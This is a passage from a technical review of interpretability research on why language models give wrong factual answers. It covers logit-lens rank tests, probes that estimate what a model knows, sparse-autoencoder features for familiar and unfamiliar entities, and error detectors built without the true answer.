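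Yu and colleagues interpret a high rank as a sign that the model has loaded the object before processing the relation. This interpretation holds when the subject comes first in the prompt, as in "Asprey's headquarters are in", but not when the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is". In the second prompt, a language such as Dutch may rank high partly because the model has already processed "mother tongue".

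Still, the patching results and the outward signs point to a real difference between the two groups of errors. But the percentages in the table depend heavily on the model and the test, and they are weak evidence about any single error. In particular, an extraction failure need not mean that the model knows the fact well enough to state it when the question is worded differently.

### Diagnosis without the answer

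The rank test cannot serve as a detector because it needs the true answer, and anyone who has that answer can compare it directly with the model's. Low ranks would also catch only 22.1 per cent of Llama-2's errors, since the other 77.9 per cent pass the test, as most correct answers do. Ranking the model's own answer would remove the need for the true one, but a wrong answer that comes from a strong association with the subject would also rank high.

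In the earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues built a detector that does not need the true answer. They estimated how strongly each of many internal values in GPT-2 XL affects the probability of the model's own answer. A logistic regression then used 4,800 of these estimates to predict whether the answer was wrong. It was right 70.7 per cent of the time on ParaRel, 69.8 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, and 60.8 per cent on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Random guessing scored 50 per cent. On each dataset, the best of the simpler features they tried, such as gradients, came within 1.5 percentage points, so tracing causes added little to the prediction. The published version leaves out this detector and instead presents a way to correct errors, a form of fine-tuning that promotes the true answer in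 MLP and attention outputs. After this fine-tuning, Llama-2 correctly answered 47.6 per cent of reworded Natural Questions items that it had originally got wrong, against 41.8 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

*TriLens* (2026), a newer detector, also uses the lens but does not use the true answer. It reads three internal vectors in each layer with the lens and records only the entropy of each reading, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. For Llama-3 8B this gives 96 numbers per token. With a single layer per model and dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 for Qwen2.5 7B on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers, to 0.86 for Llama-3 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The layer varied from the first to the fortieth. In Gemma-2 9B alone, it was layer 1 or 2 for two datasets and layer 40 for the other two.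 A signal from one particular step of recall would probably appear at a more consistent depth.

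## When a model holds a fact and still gets it wrong

Calling an error an extraction failure implies that the model had the right answer but did not use it. Yu and colleagues treated a high rank for the right answer in the lens as evidence that the model had it. Other researchers use different evidence, and a fact can pass one test but fail another.

Suppose a model places the invented company Halden Shipping in London instead of Oslo. In a rewording test, researchers ask for the same fact in other words and count it as present if any wording brings out the right answer. The model might answer "Oslo" when asked "Which city is Halden Shipping based in?" An internal reading uses the lens or a probe to look for the answer in the network's vectors, regardless of what the model writes. "Oslo" might rank high at the word "Shipping". In a judging test, researchers supply candidate answers and check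 whether the model rates the right one above the wrong ones. The model might rate "Oslo" above "London" only once a researcher suggests it. These tests measure different abilities, and only the rewording test requires the model to produce the answer itself.

### One fact, asked in several ways

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) reworded prompts to find facts that a model gets right with one wording and wrong with another. They wrote up to four wordings for each relation in CounterFact, which gave over 30,000 prompts, and ran them through the chat version of Llama-2 7B. An answer counted as correct if the true object appeared among its first ten tokens. They then compared a wording that worked with one that failed for the same fact. For example, the model can complete "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with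 mathematics, but it continues "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

That second output is unhelpful but makes no false claim about Barrow. When the researchers sorted about 200 errors by hand, only a little over half named a wrong entity. The others expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant.

For each pair of prompts, they followed three words through the layers at the last token. The table gives the share of prompts in which each word ranked high in the logit lens, taken at the layer where this was most common and averaged over relations:

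| Word followed | Ranked first (%) | In the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True object, prompt answered correctly | 77.6 | 93.2 |
| True object, prompt answered wrongly | 31.3 | 56.7 |
| The model's wrong output | 68.0 | 92.7 |

When the model fails, the true object usually doesn't rank first at the last token in any layer before the output. But it often comes close, and in one of the paper's examples it becomes about as probable as in the successful run before later layers lower its probability. Late MLPs contribute by lowering the true object's score and raising the wrong word's.

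In a correct answer, the probability of the final output also starts near zero and climbs steeply around layer 20 of 32, which fits the extraction step. The probability of a wrong output has no such jump. The tuned lens shows the wrong output well before layer 20, while the ordinary lens shows it only in the last two layers. Jiang and colleagues interpret wrong outputs as early guesses that the model carries forward without extracting the fact.

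They turned these curves into a detector that does not need the true answer. It feeds the probability of the model's first output token at each layer, under both lenses, into a linear support vector machine (a simple classifier), which predicts whether the answer is wrong. Its accuracy was 87.9 per cent for Llama 7B, 87.8 for Llama 13B, 86.5 for OPT-6.7B and 82.2 for Pythia 6.9B.

These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy. The paper's accuracy table gives no baseline, though a classifier that approved every answer would score 70 per cent if 70 per cent of the answers were correct. The researchers also shuffled the curves before holding out a fifth for testing, so different wordings of one fact could end up in both the training and the test data. And because many of the errors are replies such as "not clear", the classifier may be partly detecting that the model has begun a generic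 phrase instead of a name.

### Ranking the right answer above the wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as a matter of degree. They collect plausible answers to a question $q$, pair each correct answer $a$ with each wrong one $\tilde{a}$, and count how often a scoring function $S$ gives the correct answer the higher score:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

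Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The measure works like AUROC within a single question. A fact's score $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all wordings of the question, and knowledge is perfect when $K = 1$.

The result depends on the scoring function. External functions use only the model's token probabilities, either the probability that it generates the answer or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal functions can use the network's hidden values. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

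In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B has to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is misleading because BMW makes an engine called B58. There are two correct candidate answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gives the correct answer a higher probability of being generated in only three pairs, because it gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Asking the model whether each answer is true ranks five pairs correctly. A linear probe on the model's hidden state, after it has read the question and one candidate answer, ranks all eight correctly.

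The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the true answer if the model had never produced it. The probe, trained on separate questions, beat the best external function for every model and relation. The average gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to an internal score of 0.70 against an external score of 0.50. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked whether an answer was true.

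In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these rankings could be luck, since a random ranking with four distinct wrong candidates would put the true answer first one time in five. The result therefore means more for questions with many wrong candidates. But choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from the 1,000 samples also raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and to 32.0 per cent when the researchers added the missing true answers to the samples. The probe evidently detects information about correctness that the model's most likely answer does not reflect.

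It is less clear whether this amounts to "having" the fact. When "Volvo Buses" is in the prompt, the model can recall the attributes of Volvo Buses and may find the B58 among them, but it cannot do that when it must come up with the name itself. A high score in a judging test may therefore reflect an association from the answer to the subject, whereas an error counts as an extraction failure only if the model has an association from the subject to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues also define knowledge as an average over many wordings of a question, but they used only one because generating and marking so many answers takes a lot of computation.

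### How many errors concern stored facts

Researchers have sorted larger models by behaviour alone, since outsiders cannot inspect the vectors of commercial systems. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on it. To find out whether a model stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it continue. For example, one passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model had to supply Bobby Paterson. In a second task, the model answered a question placed after the same passage. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right.

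To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer four questions correctly without the passage, again in a majority of its answers to each. Two wordings ask which bassist helped to form Love and Money, and two ask which band Paterson helped to form. The researchers run these questions with and without reasoning, which is intermediate text or computation that the model generates before its answer. The table below shows their results for six of the models, as percentages of facts. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of facts that the model stores among those it fails to recall even with reasoning.

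| Model | Not stored | Stored, never recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly | Stored share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 13 |

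Nearly all of the small Gemma model's failures involve facts it does not store, while most of the large commercial models' failures involve facts they do store. In Gemini 3 Pro, rare and popular facts also differed more in recall than in storage. The model stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited fifth, but it directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6 per cent of the stored popular ones.

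The definitions account for part of this. A model counts as storing a fact after one success, but as knowing it only after four. If it passed each question with an independent probability of 0.9, it would count as knowing only $0.9^4$, or 66 per cent, of the facts. So these figures are not error rates on ordinary questions. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on, and models may more often fail to store less prominent facts from elsewhere.

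"Stored but not recalled" is also broader than extraction failure. A passage about the band Love and Money can trigger a memorised sentence even if the early layers add nothing about Paterson when the model reads the band's name in a short question. Under the recall account, that would be an enrichment failure, although the fact is somewhere in the parameters. Showing that a model stores a fact therefore doesn't show which step of recall failed.

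*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's errors on facts it knows from its errors on facts it lacks. The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia and search questions. It counted a fact as known if the model consistently answered a direct question about it correctly, then changed the prompt without changing its meaning and looked for errors. Questions the model consistently got wrong formed the other group. To check this division, the study used steering, which shifts a model's internal values in a chosen direction while it runs. Steering should be able to bring out a fact the model has, but not supply one it lacks. Steering cut errors on known facts by up to 22 per cent and the other errors by less than 8 per cent, which supports the division. However, most errors on known facts remained, and steering may have helped only by undoing the effect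 of the changed prompt.

A model can make such errors with high certainty. *HACK* and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) both single out cases in which it does so despite knowing the answer.

### What rewording shows

In a rewording test, the number of facts a model appears to know depends on how many wordings the researchers try. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls a confident error a semantic illusion if any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting yields the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does. It counts replies such as "I don't know" separately, which avoids the mixture in the Barrow example. Trying more wordings can move an error from confabulation to semantic illusion but never back, so the confabulation rate is an upper bound on the share of facts that the model cannot recall.

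Labels from about ten wordings agreed well with those from all 30 tested (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was about 0.8). However, few wordings produced the right answer for the typical "accessible" fact. The median share was 17 per cent for Gemma and 13 per cent for Llama, or about five and four wordings out of 30.

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 detection methods and found that they flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors of either kind. Signals from inside the network were more informative about confabulations than signals from the output.

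Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, compared wording close to the source text with natural wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. The two results are compatible because these tests compared overall performance, while Kim and colleagues looked at each question. If a model gets ten facts in a hundred right only in one wording and ten others right only in the other, its accuracy is the same for both wordings, although 20 answers changed. So a wrong answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, even if rewording does not improve its average accuracy.

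### Reasoning before the answer

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as stored but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20 per cent of those they classed as not stored. It also made correct answers more consistent, which random variation between attempts would not do. By contrast, asking the Gemma models to reason step by step made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right nearly every time.

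Reasoning helps models answer questions such as where Oasis played their first gig, which is puzzling because such questions have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model was still more accurate than with no reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. The extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

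Real reasoning helps more than filler, apparently because related facts make the right one easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had written down, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with this list than with a meaningless one of similar length. In one example, it misidentified the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but got him right after listing the earlier kings. This example doesn't test recall alone, because a list of nine kings also makes the tenth easier to work out.

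The same mechanism can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 per cent of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the gap, but a smaller gap remained among attempts at the same question.

Models do not always make full use of the facts they hold. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that a cue to think step by step raised recall in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by 1.1 per cent on trivia questions and 1.3 per cent on search questions. The cue did not help with mathematics, which suggests that the models' default reasoning works better for calculation than for recall.

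### Guesses, reversed facts and questions in two steps

A model can pass a rewording test by luck, without having the fact. Suppose it knows nothing about a minor painter, but has an independent 5 per cent chance of naming the right country with each wording. The chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 per cent, after ten wordings and 79 per cent after 30. Requiring a majority of correct answers to each question, as Calderon and colleagues do, removes most of these lucky passes.

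Asking a question in several wordings does not rule out a consistent guess. A model that answers "France" for every unfamiliar painter will be right about the French ones under every wording. Common objects cause the same problem in the rank test. *Inside-Out* limits the problem by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess, such as spouses and authors. For countries and languages, researchers could ask the same question about invented painters with similar names to see whether the model gives the same answer.

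A model can sometimes recall a fact in one direction but not the other. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of the stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Earlier researchers named this weakness the reversal curse. The recall account suggests a possible explanation. To answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", a model must recall the Boardwalk club as an attribute of Oasis, while "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" requires it to recall Oasis as an attribute of the club. The model may have learned only the first association.

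Calderon and colleagues disagree, because the gap largely disappears in multiple-choice questions. For nine of the 13 models, the reversed questions were even easier in that format. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a list of options that includes Oasis lets the model start from Oasis and use the association it learned, just as a candidate answer might help the probe in *Inside-Out*. Reasoning shrank GPT-5's gap between the two directions from about nine points to two, but it could work in a similar way, since a model can propose bands and check each one. These results show that the model stores the connection in some form, but not that "Oasis" was available at the word "Boardwalk" and the model failed to extract it.

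Questions that combine two facts make it even harder to define what it means for a model to "have" the answer. To complete "The capital of the country where the Leaning Tower of Pisa stands is", a model must get from the tower to Italy and from Italy to Rome. It may hold both facts and still answer "Pisa", because the tower is most strongly associated with that city, and rewording the question might never bring out the right answer. The same shortcut can also produce a correct answer. If the question is about the Colosseum, the model can answer "Rome" because it already associates the city strongly with the building, without using the fact that Rome is Italy's capital.

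Calderon and colleagues switch reasoning off when they test whether a model stores a fact, so that they don't count facts it works out instead. The facts that a model answered correctly with reasoning but did not seem to store made up only 0.1 to 3.2 per cent of the total, depending on the model. However, their benchmark contains only single facts.

*Thinking to Recall* provides the closest evidence on questions that need several steps, which make up about a tenth of SimpleQA-Verified. Reasoning did not clearly help more with these complex questions than with simple ones. There were few complex questions, however, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the data could not rule out that reasoning gave no benefit on them. Gekhman and colleagues note that a proper comparison would need a simple and a complex version of the same question. Asking for each component fact separately would also show whether the model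 lacked one of them or had them all and failed to combine them.

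## Judging from the subject's tokens whether the model knows it

If a model has no facts about a subject, its early layers have none to add to the vectors at the subject's tokens, so those vectors should differ from the ones for a familiar name. Researchers can look for this difference before the model writes anything, and without knowing the true answer. A system could search the web for the subject, or decline to answer, whenever the name looks unfamiliar.

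The subject's tokens are a natural place to look because the model needs information about the subject there before it can use it at the last token. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched vectors in four models on eight families of prompts. Swapping the vector at the subject's token in early layers changed the answer to fit the new subject 90 to 100 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the subject's attributes are already present in those layers, because an early swap does little more than change the name. At the last token, the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject did, which matches the recall account.

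### Estimating accuracy from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to predict, from a subject's name alone, how accurate a model will be about that subject. They give the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, so that the subject isn't in the first position, where vectors often have peculiarities unrelated to the subject. They take the residual stream at the subject's last token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network (layers 23 to 25 in a 32-layer model such as Llama-2 7B).

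They rescale each coordinate to lie between 0 and 1 across a set of subjects, then average the three vectors into one vector $\mathbf{z}$. The probe has one learned weight per coordinate:

$$f(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{z}), \qquad y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

$\boldsymbol{\theta}$ holds the weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The target $y$ is the share of $n$ questions about the subject for which the model's answer $\hat{a}_i$ matches the true answer $a_i$. Training minimises the squared difference between $f(\mathbf{z})$ and $y$. For example, Pythia 12B answered 12 questions about George Washington with an accuracy of 0.67, so $y$ is 0.67 for that subject and model.

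The questions covered 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, with an average of 5.3 questions per subject. Gottesman and Geva trained on 65 per cent of the subjects and tested on another 20 per cent. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the test subjects, for KEEN and for two similar probes that read only the output of the last layer's attention or MLP:

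| Model | KEEN | Last attention output | Last MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.64 means a straight-line fit to the probe's output accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in accuracy between subjects. The subject's Wikipedia page views predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32. No probe could reach 1.0 on this test, because accuracy on five questions is a noisy measure. If a model would answer half of all possible questions about a subject correctly, its accuracy on five independent ones has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

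Gottesman and Geva also tested whether their probe, KEEN, works for longer texts. They used FActScore, which splits a generated biography into separate claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. In Pythia 12B's biography of George Washington, 74 per cent of the 35 claims were correct, and one of the errors was that he studied at the College of William and Mary. A probe trained on these scores reached a correlation of 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. A probe trained only on the short questions still reached 0.60 to 0.62, so the signal does not depend much on the format of the answer. But for Vicuna's biographies, the attention probe did almost as well as KEEN, at 0.65, and so did the logarithm of page views.

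It is less clear what the probe responds to. In one variant, Gottesman and Geva replaced the hidden vectors with their logit lens scores, which gave each word in the vocabulary its own weight and barely changed the correlations. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while word fragments and abbreviations tended to lower it. Gottesman and Geva interpret the fragments as signs of gaps in the model's knowledge. But the words that raised the prediction mostly name kinds of subject. Pythia 12B correctly answers 35 per cent of the questions about an average subject and 58 per cent of those about Chelsea Clinton, whose vector scores high on "Senator" although she has never been one. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the model knowing more about politics and sport in general. Computing the correlation separately for each kind of subject would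 show how much.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the score tracks what the model knows about the particular subject. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18, even though they had trained the probe before the fine-tuning.

### Features that respond to familiar names

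KEEN combines thousands of coordinates. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked instead for single internal features that are active only for familiar names, or only for unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction belongs to a latent, whose activation is zero on most inputs and otherwise measures how much of that direction the vector contains. As a formula,

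$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ its direction and $\mathbf{b}$ a constant vector.

Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the main analyses on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked each model to complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that a model can guess some attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or get the tested attributes wrong for an entity it knows.

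At the last token of each name, they counted how often every latent was active. A latent's separation score is its frequency on known entities minus its frequency on unknown ones, or the reverse for latents that respond to unknown names. To find latents that work for every type of entity, they ranked each one by its worst score over the four types:

$$\text{known-entity latent} = \underset{\ell,\,j}{\arg\max}\;\min_{t}\; s^{\text{known},\,t}_{\ell,j}$$

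Here $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ is the entity type. Suppose one latent scores 0.7 on players, 0.6 on films, 0.8 on cities and 0.5 on songs, while another scores 0.9 on the first three and 0.1 on songs. The first latent ranks higher because its minimum score is 0.5, while the second's is 0.1.

The best latents were active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities. The separation between the two groups increased through the layers of Gemma 2 2B until about layer 9, then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four entity types were also in the middle layers. For example, the known-entity latent is active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent is active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

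Ferrando and colleagues selected the latents for doing well on all four types, so success on those types is weak evidence of wider transfer. A better test is whether the latents work on other kinds of names. In sentences that a language model wrote, they also distinguished familiar companies, apps and monuments from invented ones such as the "Vexnor device", but the results are short lists of examples without an error rate. The researchers also checked whether the latents merely track how predictable a word is from the preceding text, and found correlations of at most 0.067.

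Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs (%) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent active | 53 | 55 | 76 |
| Known-entity latent active | 6 | 22 | 13.4 |

The result is in the expected direction, but a detector that warned only when the unknown-entity latent was active would miss 47 per cent of these new songs in Gemma 2 2B and 24 per cent in Llama. Some of the misses may be reasonable, because a new song can share its title with an older one or with a common phrase. A detector could instead warn whenever the known-entity latent is inactive. This would catch 94 per cent of the new songs in Gemma 2 2B, but it would also flag every familiar song on which that latent is inactive.

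Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and traced how the features affect one another. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it cannot find a record of such a person. Features linked to being unable to answer seem to be active by default for any user's question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and Claude answers "Basketball".

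This evidence comes from individual prompts that the researchers chose because their method worked on them. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. To get interesting effects, they had to change the features by amounts that were large relative to the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

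Later audits confirm that the latents separate known from unknown names but question whether models rely on them. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the separation in Gemma 2 2B and the finding that steering with the unknown-entity latent makes the model decline to answer. But when they set the latent only to values that occur on ordinary prompts, the model's willingness to answer barely changed. Gemma also answered questions more accurately when they used an entity's common name than when they used a rare alias, and copying the known-entity latent's value from the common name to the alias did not close the gap. So the latent seems to accompany the recall of facts without making them available. A detector can still use it, because it only needs the latent to be active at the right times. However, an alias can make the model appear not to know an entity that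 it does know, because the signal at the subject's tokens depends on the name in the prompt and not on the entity itself.

### Known subjects and unknown facts

A model can know that Michael Jordan played basketball for the Chicago Bulls without knowing his grandmother's name. A detector that reads only the subject's tokens often cannot tell these two cases apart. The prompts "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan had a grandmother called" are identical up to "Jordan", and a token cannot attend to later ones, so the vectors up to that point are the same in both prompts. Any detector that reads only those vectors gives both answers the same score, even if "basketball" is right and the grandmother's name is invented.

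If the relation came before the subject, as in "The name of the grandmother of Michael Jordan is", the vectors at "Jordan" could reflect it, but KEEN reads every name after the same three words. Gottesman and Geva acknowledge this limit, using Napoleon as an example. The probe can estimate that 55 per cent of what a model writes about him will be true, but it cannot detect that the model lacks a particular fact, such as which military academy he attended.

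The labels in Ferrando and colleagues' work have the same limit. For players, the researchers tested the model on birthplace, date of birth and teams. A player counts as known if the model gets the birthplace and a team right, even if it gets the date of birth wrong, so the latent is supposed to be active on prompts that lead to that error.

An invented example shows the cost. Suppose a model answers ten questions about Michael Jordan and gets eight right, then answers ten about an obscure teammate and gets two right. A detector that estimates these rates perfectly gives every answer about Jordan 0.8 and every answer about the teammate 0.2. There are 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The detector orders 64 of them correctly and 4 incorrectly, and the other 32 are ties, so its AUROC is

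$$\frac{64 + 32/2}{100} = 0.80$$

The overall AUROC looks respectable only because the scores separate the two players. Among the answers about Jordan alone, the AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold between the two players' scores misses both errors about him and flags the two correct answers about his teammate.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a real error of this kind. Claude was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude also said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The features were more weakly active for Karpathy than for Jordan,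 so a detector based on their strength might have flagged the answer as somewhat doubtful. But one case cannot show whether that would work in general, or whether the detector would also flag papers that Karpathy did write.

Detectors of this kind can catch errors about subjects that a model hardly recognises, such as invented people, obscure companies and songs released after its training. By design, they miss three other kinds of error. The model may know the subject well but lack the fact in question. Extraction may fail after enrichment has worked. Or a strong association with the subject may supply the wrong answer, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that, in Llama-3 8B, the subject's vectors are about as large when the model makes this last kind of error as when it answers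 correctly.

A fine-tuning experiment by Gottesman and Geva shows that a detector can miss errors that arise after enrichment. Training Llama-2 on one subject made it worse at answering questions about others. Gottesman and Geva picked 85 subjects whose KEEN scores had not fallen along with accuracy. For these subjects, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between, accuracy recovered to within about 0.01 of its original level on average. The information was still at the subject's tokens, as the score implied, but later layers had stopped the model from using it.

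These blind spots matter more for some models than for others. Enrichment failures were the majority of GPT-J's errors in Yu and colleagues' rank test, but less than a quarter of Llama-2's. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that large commercial models mostly fail on facts they store, while the smallest Gemma model mostly fails on facts it lacks. This pattern suggests that unfamiliar names explain a smaller share of errors as models improve, although a stored fact may still not reach the subject's tokens.

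Detectors also raise false alarms. A model may correctly guess from a cyclist's Italian-sounding name that he was born in Italy, even if it has never encountered him, and a detector will flag the answer because the name is unfamiliar. This does little harm if the warning triggers a web search, but if it makes the model refuse, the user loses a correct answer.

A model's familiarity with a name and its readiness to give a specific answer also appear at different layers. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether an entity had occurred in a model's training data, and they worked best on layers just before the middle. Other probes predicted whether the model would complete a prompt with something specific or generic. These were no better than chance in early layers but did well in later ones, especially in a model with 12 billion parameters. An entity can also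 occur in the training data without the model knowing facts about it.

To tell apart two facts about one subject, a detector generally has to read the network after the model has processed the relation. Ferrando and colleagues also tried this, and their best-known figure for predicting errors, an AUROC of 0.732, comes from this test and not from the latents at the entity's tokens. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and read its vectors at the token "model", which comes after the question and just before the answer. They removed the questions that the model refused, and dropped basketball players altogether because it refused almost all questions about them. They then looked for the latent whose average activation differed most reliably between correct and wrong answers for films, cities and songs. This latent is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as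 a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

They also found that in Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads that extract attributes, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, attended more to the entity's last token when the model knew the entity. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the entity more than steering with random latents did in 9 of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and in all 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 1 of 10 for Gemma 2 9B.

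## Attention to the constraint and the SAT Probe

The model has processed both the name and the question by the last token. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used attention at this position to predict errors in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They proposed that an answer is probably wrong when the model barely attends to the part of the question that the answer has to fit.

### Factual questions as constraints

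Many questions do not fit the pattern of subject, relation and object, such as a request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore describe a factual question as a set of constraints:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{(C_1, V_1), \dots, (C_K, V_K)\}$$

$C_k$ is the sequence of tokens that names the $k$-th constraining entity. $V_k$ is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the model's answer $Y$ satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is a factual error if $V_k(Y) = 0$ for at least one $k$.

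A simple fact has one constraint. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", $C_1$ is "Danielle Darrieux", and $V_1$ returns 1 if the answer is French. The constraint tokens come from the subject, while the relation and the object determine which answers the verifier accepts. The words "mother tongue" are not part of $C_1$, so a measure of attention to the constraint ignores attention to them.

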